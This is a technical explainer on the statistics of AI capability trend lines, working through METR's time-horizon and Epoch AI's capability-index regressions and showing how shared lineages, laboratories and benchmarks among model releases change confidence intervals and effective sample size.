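# Fitting AI capability trends to few and correlated model releases

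## How a capability trend is fitted and what its error bars assume

An AI capability trend is a straight line fitted to the test scores of successive AI models, plotted by release date. The slope gives the pace of improvement, and forecasters extend the line to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability. Two such trends come up most often. METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

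Trend lines like these are fitted to few data points. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted METR's original trend to 12 models spread over six years, and every model in their results table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Standard formulas for a line's uncertainty count each point as a separate piece of evidence. That assumption is doubtful for AI models, which affects how much anyone should trust a published growth rate or a forecast based on it.

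A *release* is one AI model made public on a given date and entered in a trend as one data point. An analyst gives each release a score, takes the logarithm if the score grows exponentially, and fits a straight line to the results by regressing them on release date. Taking the logarithm makes a straight line suitable because the logarithm of a quantity that doubles every seven months, for example, rises by the same amount each month. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is in doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the *doubling time* in days.

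### METR's two stages

METR scores a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with 50% success. To measure how long each task takes a person, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses an expert's estimate if nobody succeeded. The tasks in the original suite range from one second to 30 hours of human time. For example, picking out a shell script in a list of files takes three seconds, and speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

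In the first stage METR fits a success curve to each model separately. The formula of Kwa and colleagues amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the human time for that task, and h and β are two numbers estimated from the model's passes and fails. When t equals h the fraction is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model should manage 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. METR estimates h and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the pair that makes the observed results most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

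A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A doubling in task length may also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

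The second stage regresses the logarithm of the horizon on release date using ordinary least squares. Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days that comes from resampling tasks and attempts, not releases. They considered fitting curves but expected the extra parameters to fit noise, because they had 12 points and a straight line already explained at least 96% of the variance.

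The second stage treats each horizon as an exact number, although it is an estimate and often a loose one. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors complained that many readers overstate the precision of these estimates. The imprecision matters less for the slope, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its steepness. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through both stages. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

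### One scale from many benchmarks

A benchmark separates models only in its middle range, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that each model has a single capability score, much like a chess player's rating, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Models that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so two models can be compared on the same scale even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks.

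The current formula, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

with C for the model's capability (its ECI), D for the benchmark's difficulty and α for the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, can serve to show what the slope does. At the same difficulty of 145.4 points, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope.

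Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian model. For each AI model, it reports the mean and a 90% credible interval, the range that holds the middle 90% of the probability. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. The estimates don't use release dates, which matter only when someone later fits a trend to the scores. Fitting that trend doesn't require taking the logarithm of the scores, because a gain of 5 points already corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon when the index was launched, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

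Because the scores are fitted jointly, a new benchmark result for one model can shift the scores of others, and their errors are partly shared. The ECI and METR trends also share some data. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks behind the scores of 264 models, including METR's time horizons. Agreement between the two trends is therefore slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

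### Four releases, worked by hand

In January 2026 METR re-estimated its horizons on a suite enlarged from 170 to 228 tasks. The table lists four 2025 releases from that version and the number of days from the first release to each. Newer results are available, for example in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but these four releases are enough for the arithmetic.

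| Release | Company | Day | Horizon (minutes) | METR's interval (minutes) | Log₂ of horizon | Residual (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0 | 60 | 32–106 | 5.907 | −0.301 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 51 | 121 | 74–201 | 6.919 | +0.287 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 164 | 214 | 117–480 | 7.741 | +0.170 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 273 | 320 | 170–729 | 8.322 | −0.156 |

The regression starts from the equation

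yᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the release day, yᵢ is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, and a and b are the unknown height and slope of the true line. The error eᵢ is whatever puts release i above or below that line, for instance a set of tasks that happened to suit the model, or a training run that went unusually well. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points, and the slope of that line is

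b̂ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages, 122 days and 7.222. The squared distances of the four dates from their average add up to 14,884 + 5,041 + 1,764 + 22,801 = 44,490. The products in the numerator add up to 369.9. Dividing gives 0.00831 doublings per day, or one doubling every 120 days.

A *residual* is the distance of a release from the fitted line. It is used to estimate the error, which cannot be observed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes, compared with 74 on the line, and o3 has 121, compared with 99. Measured in doublings, the squared residuals sum to 0.226. The variance is estimated by dividing this sum by the *degrees of freedom*, the number of points minus the number of quantities estimated from them. A line has two such quantities, height and slope, and can fit any two points exactly, so four points leave two degrees of freedom. The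 estimated variance is therefore 0.226 / 2 = 0.113. Its square root, written s, is 0.336 doublings, so a typical release is about 26% off the line.

The *standard error* of the slope says how much the slope would typically vary if the errors came out differently:

SE = s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = 0.336 / 210.9 = 0.00159

The standard error is larger when the points are more scattered or span a shorter range of dates. A *confidence interval* is the slope plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. If the regression's assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true slope. The multiple is 1.96 with a great many points. With few points, s is a poor estimate, so the multiple must be larger, rising to 2.23 at ten degrees of freedom and 4.30 at two. Here the margin is 4.30 × 0.00159 = 0.00686, so the interval for the slope runs from 0.00145 to 0.01517 doublings per day. The doubling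 time is the inverse of the slope, which gives a range of 66 to 687 days.

The four releases are compatible with a doubling time anywhere from about two months to nearly two years. An analyst who used 1.96 would report an interval of 87 to 193 days, which is far too narrow.

The width of the interval is also unreliable. On METR's older suite, the same four releases had horizons of 56, 94, 138 and 289 minutes. The same calculation on those values gives a similar doubling time, 124 days, with an interval of 82 to 256 days. The newer interval is more than three times as wide, mainly because o3's horizon rose from 94 minutes to 121. Changing only o3 back to 94 in the newer data shrinks the interval to between 74 and 233 days.

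METR (2026) also revised the January values in March 2026, after correcting a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cutting the horizons of all four releases by the same percentage would not change the slope, but a 20% cut to Claude Opus 4.5 alone would lengthen the doubling time from 120 to about 138 days.

A confidence interval concerns the line. Someone who wants to know where the next release will land needs a *prediction interval*, which adds the scatter of single releases around the line. For a release on day x₀ its half-width is the same multiple, 4.30, times

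s·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

with n for the number of points. The leading 1 is the scatter of the new release; without it the formula gives the confidence interval for the height of the line on that day. A year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet the fitted line reaches about 10 hours. The confidence interval there runs from 2.9 to 36 hours and the prediction interval from 2 to 50. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026, came out at just under 12 hours after the March correction. That is close to the line, though an interval from 2 to 50 hours would have been hard to miss. Even this range supposes that the trend keeps its slope. Kwa and colleagues declined to put numbers on future changes in the trend, and said that large uncertainty may be appropriate in a prediction interval for a long-term forecast.

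All of these formulas also suppose that the errors are independent. The horizons themselves plainly are not, since they rise together, and the regression does not require them to be. What it requires is that the *deviations* from the true line be unrelated: if somebody learned that o3 lay above the line, that should tell them nothing about whether GPT-5 did. Without this condition the variance of the slope is

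Var(b̂) = ΣᵢΣⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)·Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) / [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]²

where Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ), the covariance, measures how far two errors tend to go up and down together. Four releases produce sixteen terms in the double sum. Four of them are the variances of the single errors, and the other twelve come from the six possible pairs, each counted twice. Independence sets those twelve to zero. If the errors also have equal variance σ², what remains is σ² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², and the standard error above is the square root of that with s in place of σ. (The multiple of 4.30 further requires errors that follow a normal distribution.) The data offer little help in checking the condition, since nobody can estimate six covariances from two degrees of freedom.

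In the table, both OpenAI releases lie above the line and both Anthropic releases lie below it, which could mean that each company has a persistent lead or lag. But a gradually flattening trend would produce the same pattern, with the two middle points above the line and the two outer ones below it. On the older suite, GPT-5 falls below the line and the pattern disappears. Four residuals are too few to tell which explanation is right. The standard error of 0.00159 assumes that the four releases are independent, which they may not be, since two are from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

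## Why model releases are not independent

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a paper on the marriage customs of about 350 peoples, in which he compared how often two customs occurred together with how often they would by chance. Among 65 of the peoples, a husband lived permanently with his wife's family, and among 45, a husband and his wife's relatives ceremonially avoided one another. By chance alone, about eight peoples would have both customs, but Tylor found 14. Francis Galton, the statistician chairing the meeting, objected that nobody could judge such a result without knowing how independent the peoples were, because some might have taken their customs from a common source. If all 14 had inherited both customs from three ancestral peoples, Tylor had only three independent pieces of evidence.

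Galton's objection is the earliest clear statement of the difficulty, which anthropologists still call Galton's problem. It applies to capability trends because the regression assumes that releases deviate from the trend independently, but many releases share a base model, a laboratory, a new training method or the tests used to score them.

### Common ancestry

Developers rarely build a release from scratch. They train a large base model on text, which is expensive, and then turn it into one or more products with further training. A *lineage* is a set of releases that descend from a common base model or training programme, usually at one laboratory. For example, The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share a base model, and that Fable 5 adds safeguards for sensitive requests. Anthropic also describes their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as one underlying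 model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. An analyst who included both in a trend would learn almost nothing from the second.

Models from different companies can also share ancestry. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes training six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's R1 model. Laboratories also use much of the same public web text, so even models built on separate base models share some training data.

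Shared ancestry affects true capability, because everything built on a base model that is unusually good for its date starts from a higher level. Further training can still change the final score. DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and released it 25 days after V3. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, V3 has an ECI of 133.1 and R1 has 139.7. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the 6.6 points added by the extra training equal nearly six months of progress at that rate.

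Even two versions of one model can deviate from the trend in opposite directions. OpenAI's o3-pro is o3 with more computing time for each answer, and it scores 147.5 to o3's 147.1. o3 is 1.4 points above the line that Epoch AI fits through record-setting reasoning models. The line had risen 2.1 points by the time o3-pro came out 55 days later, so o3-pro is 0.3 points below it. A common ancestor is therefore a better reason to expect similar deviations when two models are released in the same month than when they are released half a year apart.

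One release's score sometimes includes answers from another release. When a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic reroutes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks, The Decoder reported. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed about 4% of the output to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Such overlap changes a model's measured score but not its underlying capability.

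### One laboratory

A laboratory keeps most of its staff, computing power and methods when it moves to a new base model, so its lead or lag can persist from one base model to the next. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 scored 3.9, 3.8 and 2.1 points below Epoch AI's frontier line, extended where necessary. Meta's Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Spark 1.2 scored 7.0, 8.8 and 9.0 points below it. A reader who knew only the first score in each series could have guessed that Meta's next release would be further behind than Anthropic's.

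The version numbers suggest that Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2 are updates of the first model, so the steady lag may come from a common base model, from Meta's general position, or from both. Separating these effects would require several base models from each laboratory, and outsiders often don't know which releases share a base model.

Staff and computing power affect a model's true capability, but a laboratory's release policy affects the date at which it is plotted. Epoch AI gives o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. The trend line is 4.5 points lower at the earlier date, 117 days before the release, so the same score plotted there would be nearly six points above the line instead of 1.4. That difference is an upper limit on the effect of waiting, because OpenAI changed the model between the December preview and the April release. A laboratory that regularly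 announces early and releases late would shift all its points in the same direction.

### A new method in many laboratories

A *common shock* is a change, such as a new training method, that affects many laboratories' releases at about the same time. The clearest case began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train these models to reason at length before answering. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had all released reasoning models.

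Scores rose at all four laboratories, but by different amounts. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 6.7 ECI points more than the previous month's GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 points more than V3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points more than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although that gain also reflects four months of other improvements. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored only 1.0 point more than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Epoch AI also notes that the faster growth of its index since 2024 roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning at frontier laboratories.

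These capability gains are real, and they create dependence between companies that share no base model or staff. This dependence is visible in the residuals from an ordinary least-squares line. The line is fitted to the best release on each of the 18 dates when the ECI record rose, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Four of those releases came out between February and June 2024, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI. All four lie between 3.5 and 4.2 points below the line. They came before reasoning training, while most of the releases that determine the line came after it. GPT-4 adds to the shortfall because it lies 9 points above the line and pulls the line's early end up.

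The size of this dependence varies with the line fitted. When Epoch AI fits one line to reasoning models and another to the rest, the same four releases lie only 1.1 to 2.7 points below their fitted values. Some of the apparent correlation between releases therefore comes from fitting a straight line to a trend that bends. An analyst who counted laboratories instead of releases would still miss the dependence, because the shock reached all the laboratories within months.

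### One test for everyone

The last source of dependence affects only the measured score. METR derives every horizon from the same suite of tasks, and Epoch AI estimates all its scores in one joint fit, so each score depends on the others.

Refitting the index usually shifts scores only slightly, but even small shifts can change which model holds a record. In an edition of the index whose newest models date from December 2025, Epoch AI put GPT-5.2 at 152.0, two points behind Gemini 3 Pro. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 had risen to 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro had slipped to 153.1. The scores moved because the evidence and the scale fitted to it had changed, not because either model's capabilities had.

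The choice of benchmarks can favour all of a laboratory's releases. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software-engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A broader set of coding benchmarks in the index would probably favour Fable 5.1, and other Anthropic releases too if they share its strengths. Developers can also train towards well-known benchmarks, which raises their releases' scores without an equal gain in general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

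A shared test distorts the slope when it overstates the capability of some releases more than others, especially if those releases cluster at one end of the period. For example, if recent training methods happen to suit the test's tasks, all the recent points will be too high and the fitted line will be too steep.

### Counting the ECI record

A *record-setting release* scores higher than every earlier one. The scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026 include 23 such releases from GPT-4 onwards. They came out on 18 dates, because OpenAI released two record-setting models at once on five occasions: o1-preview with o1-mini, o3 with o4-mini, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each with a Pro version.

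GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April 2026 with scores of 158.7 and 161.7. Both beat the previous record of 158.6, GPT-5.5 by 0.1 points. Treating them as two observations of the pace of progress would count one launch twice. Epoch AI avoids this by fitting its trend to only the higher-scoring model from each release date.

However, counting release dates misses some duplicates. OpenAI released o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro about two months after o3 and GPT-5, but each Pro version is the earlier model with more computation per answer. The last column of the table merges releases that share a date or are known to be versions of the same model.

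| Laboratory | Record-setting releases | Distinct dates | After merging versions of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 | 13 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 18 | 16 |

Even the 16 are not independent, since 11 come from one company. The leading model also changes more often than the leading company. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. The September scores also show 17 changes, and in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another.

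OpenAI's influence on Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models is hard to detect because OpenAI supplied ten of the 13 releases, so its releases largely determine the line. A lead shared by all ten would raise the line and barely affect the residuals. The average distance of OpenAI's releases from the line is only 0.1 points, which is compatible with a large lead or none.

The totals also depend on the edition. A mid-2026 edition from Epoch AI had 23 record-setting releases on 17 dates, again with 18 from OpenAI, but the list was slightly different. It counted Claude Opus 4.6 as a record because its score of 155.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro's 154.7, but left out Claude Fable 5, whose 161.0 was just below GPT-5.5 Pro's score. By September both results had reversed. GPT-6 Astra and then later models have since taken the record, and the two that top the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra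 at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Similar answers and similar deviations

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that language models resemble one another. It compares the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random choice among the three wrong ones would give 33%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar mistakes even when they came from different developers.

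High accuracy alone can make models look similar. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly must agree on at least 80% of them, however they were built. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) therefore uses a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It still finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

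In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) tried to recover the family tree of models with a method borrowed from genetics. They gave the models the same text openings, treated each opening as a gene and each continuation as a variant of that gene, and computed how far apart the models were. The resulting trees matched known relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models, and the distances helped to predict benchmark scores. This does not show that related models deviate from a trend in the same way, because models of the same generation would have similar scores anyway.

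Evidence of descent can be much firmer with access to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from separate random weights. When run on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models, the test correctly identified every related pair. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can run it on the releases that hold the ECI record, because the companies keep those weights private. Two models with separate starting weights also count as independent in this test even if one laboratory trained both on the same data.

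Fitting a trend requires knowing how alike the models' deviations from it are, and none of these studies measures that. Models can make very similar mistakes and still deviate in opposite directions. Suppose that a test has 100 questions and that the trend predicts a score of 50 in January and 60 in July. A model released in January scores 53, and another released in July scores 57. The January model could fail all 43 questions that the July model fails, so that their mistakes overlap as much as their scores allow, but it is three points above the trend while the July model is three points below. Models can also deviate together while their mistakes become less alike. For example, two laboratories might obtain more computing power in the same month and each gain five points on different questions.

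The quantity that matters is the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ: the share of variance common to members of one group. Here the group is a lineage, and the variance is that of the deviations from trend. The simplest model splits the deviation of release i in lineage j into two parts,

eᵢⱼ = uⱼ + vᵢⱼ

where uⱼ is common to the whole lineage and vᵢⱼ belongs to the single release. If the parts are independent of each other, with variances τ² and ω², then

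ρ = τ² / (τ² + ω²)

For example, if the part shared within a lineage has a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings and the individual part has one of 0.3, ρ is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.31. Two releases from the same lineage have a covariance of ρ times the total variance. Two releases from different lineages have a covariance of zero, unless a common shock affects both lineages.

Overlap in answers does affect one component of ρ. A test is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. If two models' passes and fails on individual questions have a correlation of 0.6, so do their errors from the choice of questions. If those errors make up a quarter of the variance in the deviations, and the rest comes from independent differences in true capability, the correlation between the deviations is only 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.15. Some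 of that correlation would exist even between unrelated models, since they also make similar mistakes.

Similar answers are therefore only a clue to ρ. Estimating ρ requires several lineages with several releases each, all compared with the same trend. METR's original trend had 12 models from two laboratories, and two groups are too few to estimate reliably how much groups differ.

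## Effective sample size for an average and for a slope

The *effective sample size* of a set of correlated releases is the number of independent releases that would estimate a given quantity just as precisely. The same releases can have very different effective sample sizes for the height of a trend line and for its slope. Releases that share a lineage give a less precise estimate of the height than the same number of independent releases would. Their estimate of the slope may be less or more precise, depending on when they came out.

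### The average of correlated releases

In a regression, the average of the errors determines how much too high or too low the fitted line is at the mean release date. Suppose that n releases have errors with the same variance σ², and that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², since each pair counts twice, so

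Var(ē) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of N independent errors has variance σ²/N. Setting the two variances equal and solving for N gives

effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Twelve releases with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 12 / 6.5, or 1.8 independent releases.

The variance of the average can be rewritten as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Adding releases shrinks only the second term. The first term comes from whatever the releases share, so it stays the same however many there are. If ρ is positive, the effective sample size therefore cannot exceed 1/ρ.

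| Correlation ρ | 5 releases | 12 releases | 30 releases | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Capability trends are usually fitted to between five and 30 releases. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, going from five releases to 30 increases the effective sample size by less than a third of an independent release. At ρ = 0.1, the same increase more than doubles the effective sample size, so a rough estimate of ρ is more useful than a few extra releases.

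The *design effect* is the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the points were independent. For the average above it is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Leslie Kish introduced the term in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. Surveys often interview several people in one household or village to save money, and those people tend to resemble one another. When points are correlated only within groups of m, the design effect for an average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of points by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For example, twelve releases in four lineages of three, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each lineage, have a design effect of 2, so they estimate an average as precisely as six independent releases would.

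Near-duplicates can even make an average worse. The 23 record-setting releases on the Epoch Capabilities Index include five same-day pairs. Suppose that the errors of two models released on the same day have a correlation of 0.8, and that all other errors are independent. The variances and covariances then add up to 23 + 10 × 0.8 = 31 times σ², so the average of all 23 has an effective sample size of 23² / 31, or 17.1. Keeping one model per date would give 18, because the average of all 23 gives each same-day pair twice the weight of a single release. Even with the best possible weights, including the five extra models would only raise the effective sample size to 18.6, so Epoch AI loses very little information by fitting its trend to one model per date.

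### Why a slope behaves differently

Errors common to all releases leave the slope better known than the levels, as METR remarks about its shared tasks. Only the unshared part of the error affects the slope, so when the errors of every pair of releases have correlation ρ, the variance of the slope is 1 − ρ times what it would be under independence. With a correlation of 0.5, the twelve releases are equivalent to 1.8 independent releases for estimating the height of the line and 24 for estimating its slope.

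Releases in the same group share errors that other releases don't. In the variance of a slope, the covariance of two errors is multiplied by (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄), the product of the two releases' signed distances from the mean date. If both releases came before the mean date or both came after it, the product is positive, and a shared error tilts the line and makes the slope less certain. If one came before and the other after, the product is negative, and a shared error shifts both ends of the line in the same direction without tilting it much.

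For groups of equal size m, the design effect of the slope is

1 + (m − 1)ρₓρ

where ρₓ measures how close together in time the members of a group are:

ρₓ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / [(m − 1) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

The sum in the numerator runs over all pairs within groups and counts each pair twice. If the members of each group share a release date, ρₓ is 1. If release dates are unrelated to the groups, ρₓ is close to 0. It reaches its minimum, −1/(m − 1), when every group has the same average date.

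Economists call this design effect the Kloek–Moulton factor. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, credit Teun Kloek with the case in which ρₓ is 1, and describe how Brent Moulton showed in 1990 that even a weak correlation can matter. Moulton analysed the earnings of 18,946 Americans in 49 states, using explanatory variables with one value per state. The errors within a state had a correlation of only 0.032, but the average state contributed 387 people, so the factor was about 13. The correct standard errors were therefore 3.7 times as large as the usual ones, and the effective sample size was about 1,400 people.

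Capability trend data have small groups and possibly high correlations, the opposite of Moulton's data. With three releases per lineage, Moulton's correlation of 0.032 would inflate the variance by at most 6%, while a correlation of 0.8 would inflate it by up to 160%.

In the worked example with four METR horizons, the slope had a standard error of 0.00159 doublings per day, assuming independence. Anthropic released the first and last of the four models, and OpenAI the two in between. Grouping them by company gives

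ρₓ = 2 × [(−122)(151) + (−71)(42)] / 44,490 = −0.96

If releases from the same company have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 0.52 and the standard error falls to 0.00115. If one company stayed ahead of the other, the estimated slope would barely change, because each company has both an early and a late release.

The result reverses if the similarity is between releases from the same months, which could happen if a new training method reached both companies at about the same time. Pairing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with o3, and GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5, gives a ρₓ of 0.67. With the same correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1.34 and the standard error rises to 0.00184. Both calculations hold the error variance at the value estimated from four points, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

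### Lineages released on one date

An invented example with twelve releases shows how large these effects can get. Suppose the true trend is 3 doublings a year, or one every 122 days, and releases scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1 doubling, so a typical release has about half or twice the time horizon expected for its date. Three releases come out in each of the years 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the correlation within a lineage is 0.8. The squared distances of the dates from their mean add up to 15, so with independent errors the standard error of the slope would be 1/√15, or 0.26 doublings a year.

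In Layout A, each of four lineages releases its three models on a single date, so ρₓ is 1 and the Kloek–Moulton factor is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. The effective sample size is 12 / 2.6 = 4.6, and the standard error rises to 0.42.

The analyst can't distinguish a lineage's good or bad luck from progress here, because no lineage appears on two dates. For example, suppose the first lineage is 0.9 doublings below the true line, the last is 0.9 above it, and all the other errors are zero. The fitted slope is then 3.54 doublings a year instead of 3, and the doubling time is 103 days instead of 122.

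The analyst also has fewer degrees of freedom than twelve independent releases would give. Fitting a line to all twelve releases gives exactly the same slope as fitting it to the four lineage averages, which leaves 4 − 2 = 2 degrees of freedom. Cameron and Miller attribute this rule to Donald and Lang, who showed that it is exact if the groups are the same size and their averages have independent, normally distributed errors.

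Both corrections widen the 95% interval for the doubling time. Suppose the estimated slope and scatter equal the true ones. With twelve independent releases and ten degrees of freedom, the interval runs from 102 to 151 days. The larger standard error alone would widen it to 93 to 176 days. Reducing the degrees of freedom to two as well raises the multiple of the standard error from 2.23 to 4.30, and the interval then runs from 76 to 302 days. Most of the widening comes from having only four lineages to estimate the scatter from.

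An analyst who ignored the lineages would usually report an even narrower interval than 102 to 151 days. The fitted line shifts towards whatever the few lineages have in common, so the residuals are smaller than the true errors. In Layout A, the usual formula would on average estimate a variance of 0.68 instead of 1, which would give an interval of 105 to 145 days. Cluster-robust standard errors, a common remedy, estimate the correlation within groups from the residuals, so they have the same problem when there are only a few groups.

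### Lineages that span the whole period

Layout B has the same dates and correlation of 0.8, but only three lineages, each with one release every year. Here m is 4 and every lineage has the same average date, so ρₓ is −1/3. The factor is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the standard error falls from 0.26 to 0.12 doublings a year.

This corresponds to an effective sample size of 60, meaning that the twelve releases estimate the slope as precisely as 60 independent releases with the same total scatter would. In Layout B, 80% of the variance comes from constant offsets, with one lineage always somewhat ahead of the trend and another always somewhat behind. These offsets cancel when the analyst compares each lineage with its own earlier releases, so only the other 20% of the variance adds error to the estimated slope.

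To use this, the analyst has to fit a separate height for each lineage and a common slope. Three heights and one slope leave eight degrees of freedom, and the interval for the doubling time runs from 112 to 134 days. Without separate heights, the standard regression formula would give a standard error of about 0.24, twice the true one, because it treats the offsets between lineages as random noise from one release to the next. Ignoring lineages can therefore make an interval too wide as well as too narrow.

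For the height of the line, however, the design effect in Layout B is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, so the twelve releases give only as much precision as about 3.5 independent ones. The height is averaged over three lineage offsets, and releasing more models from the same lineages would not add any.

The effect of the lineages depends on ρ. With ρ = 0.31, as in the previous section's example, the standard error would be 0.33 in Layout A and 0.21 in Layout B. These values are still on opposite sides of 0.26, but closer to it.

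The offsets cancel completely only if all lineages cover the same years. Suppose one of the three starts in year 2, which leaves ten releases. If that lineage is ahead of the trend, it raises only the late end of the line. The standard error of the slope rises from 0.12 to 0.19 when a single line is fitted to all the releases. Fitting a separate height for each lineage lowers it to 0.14.

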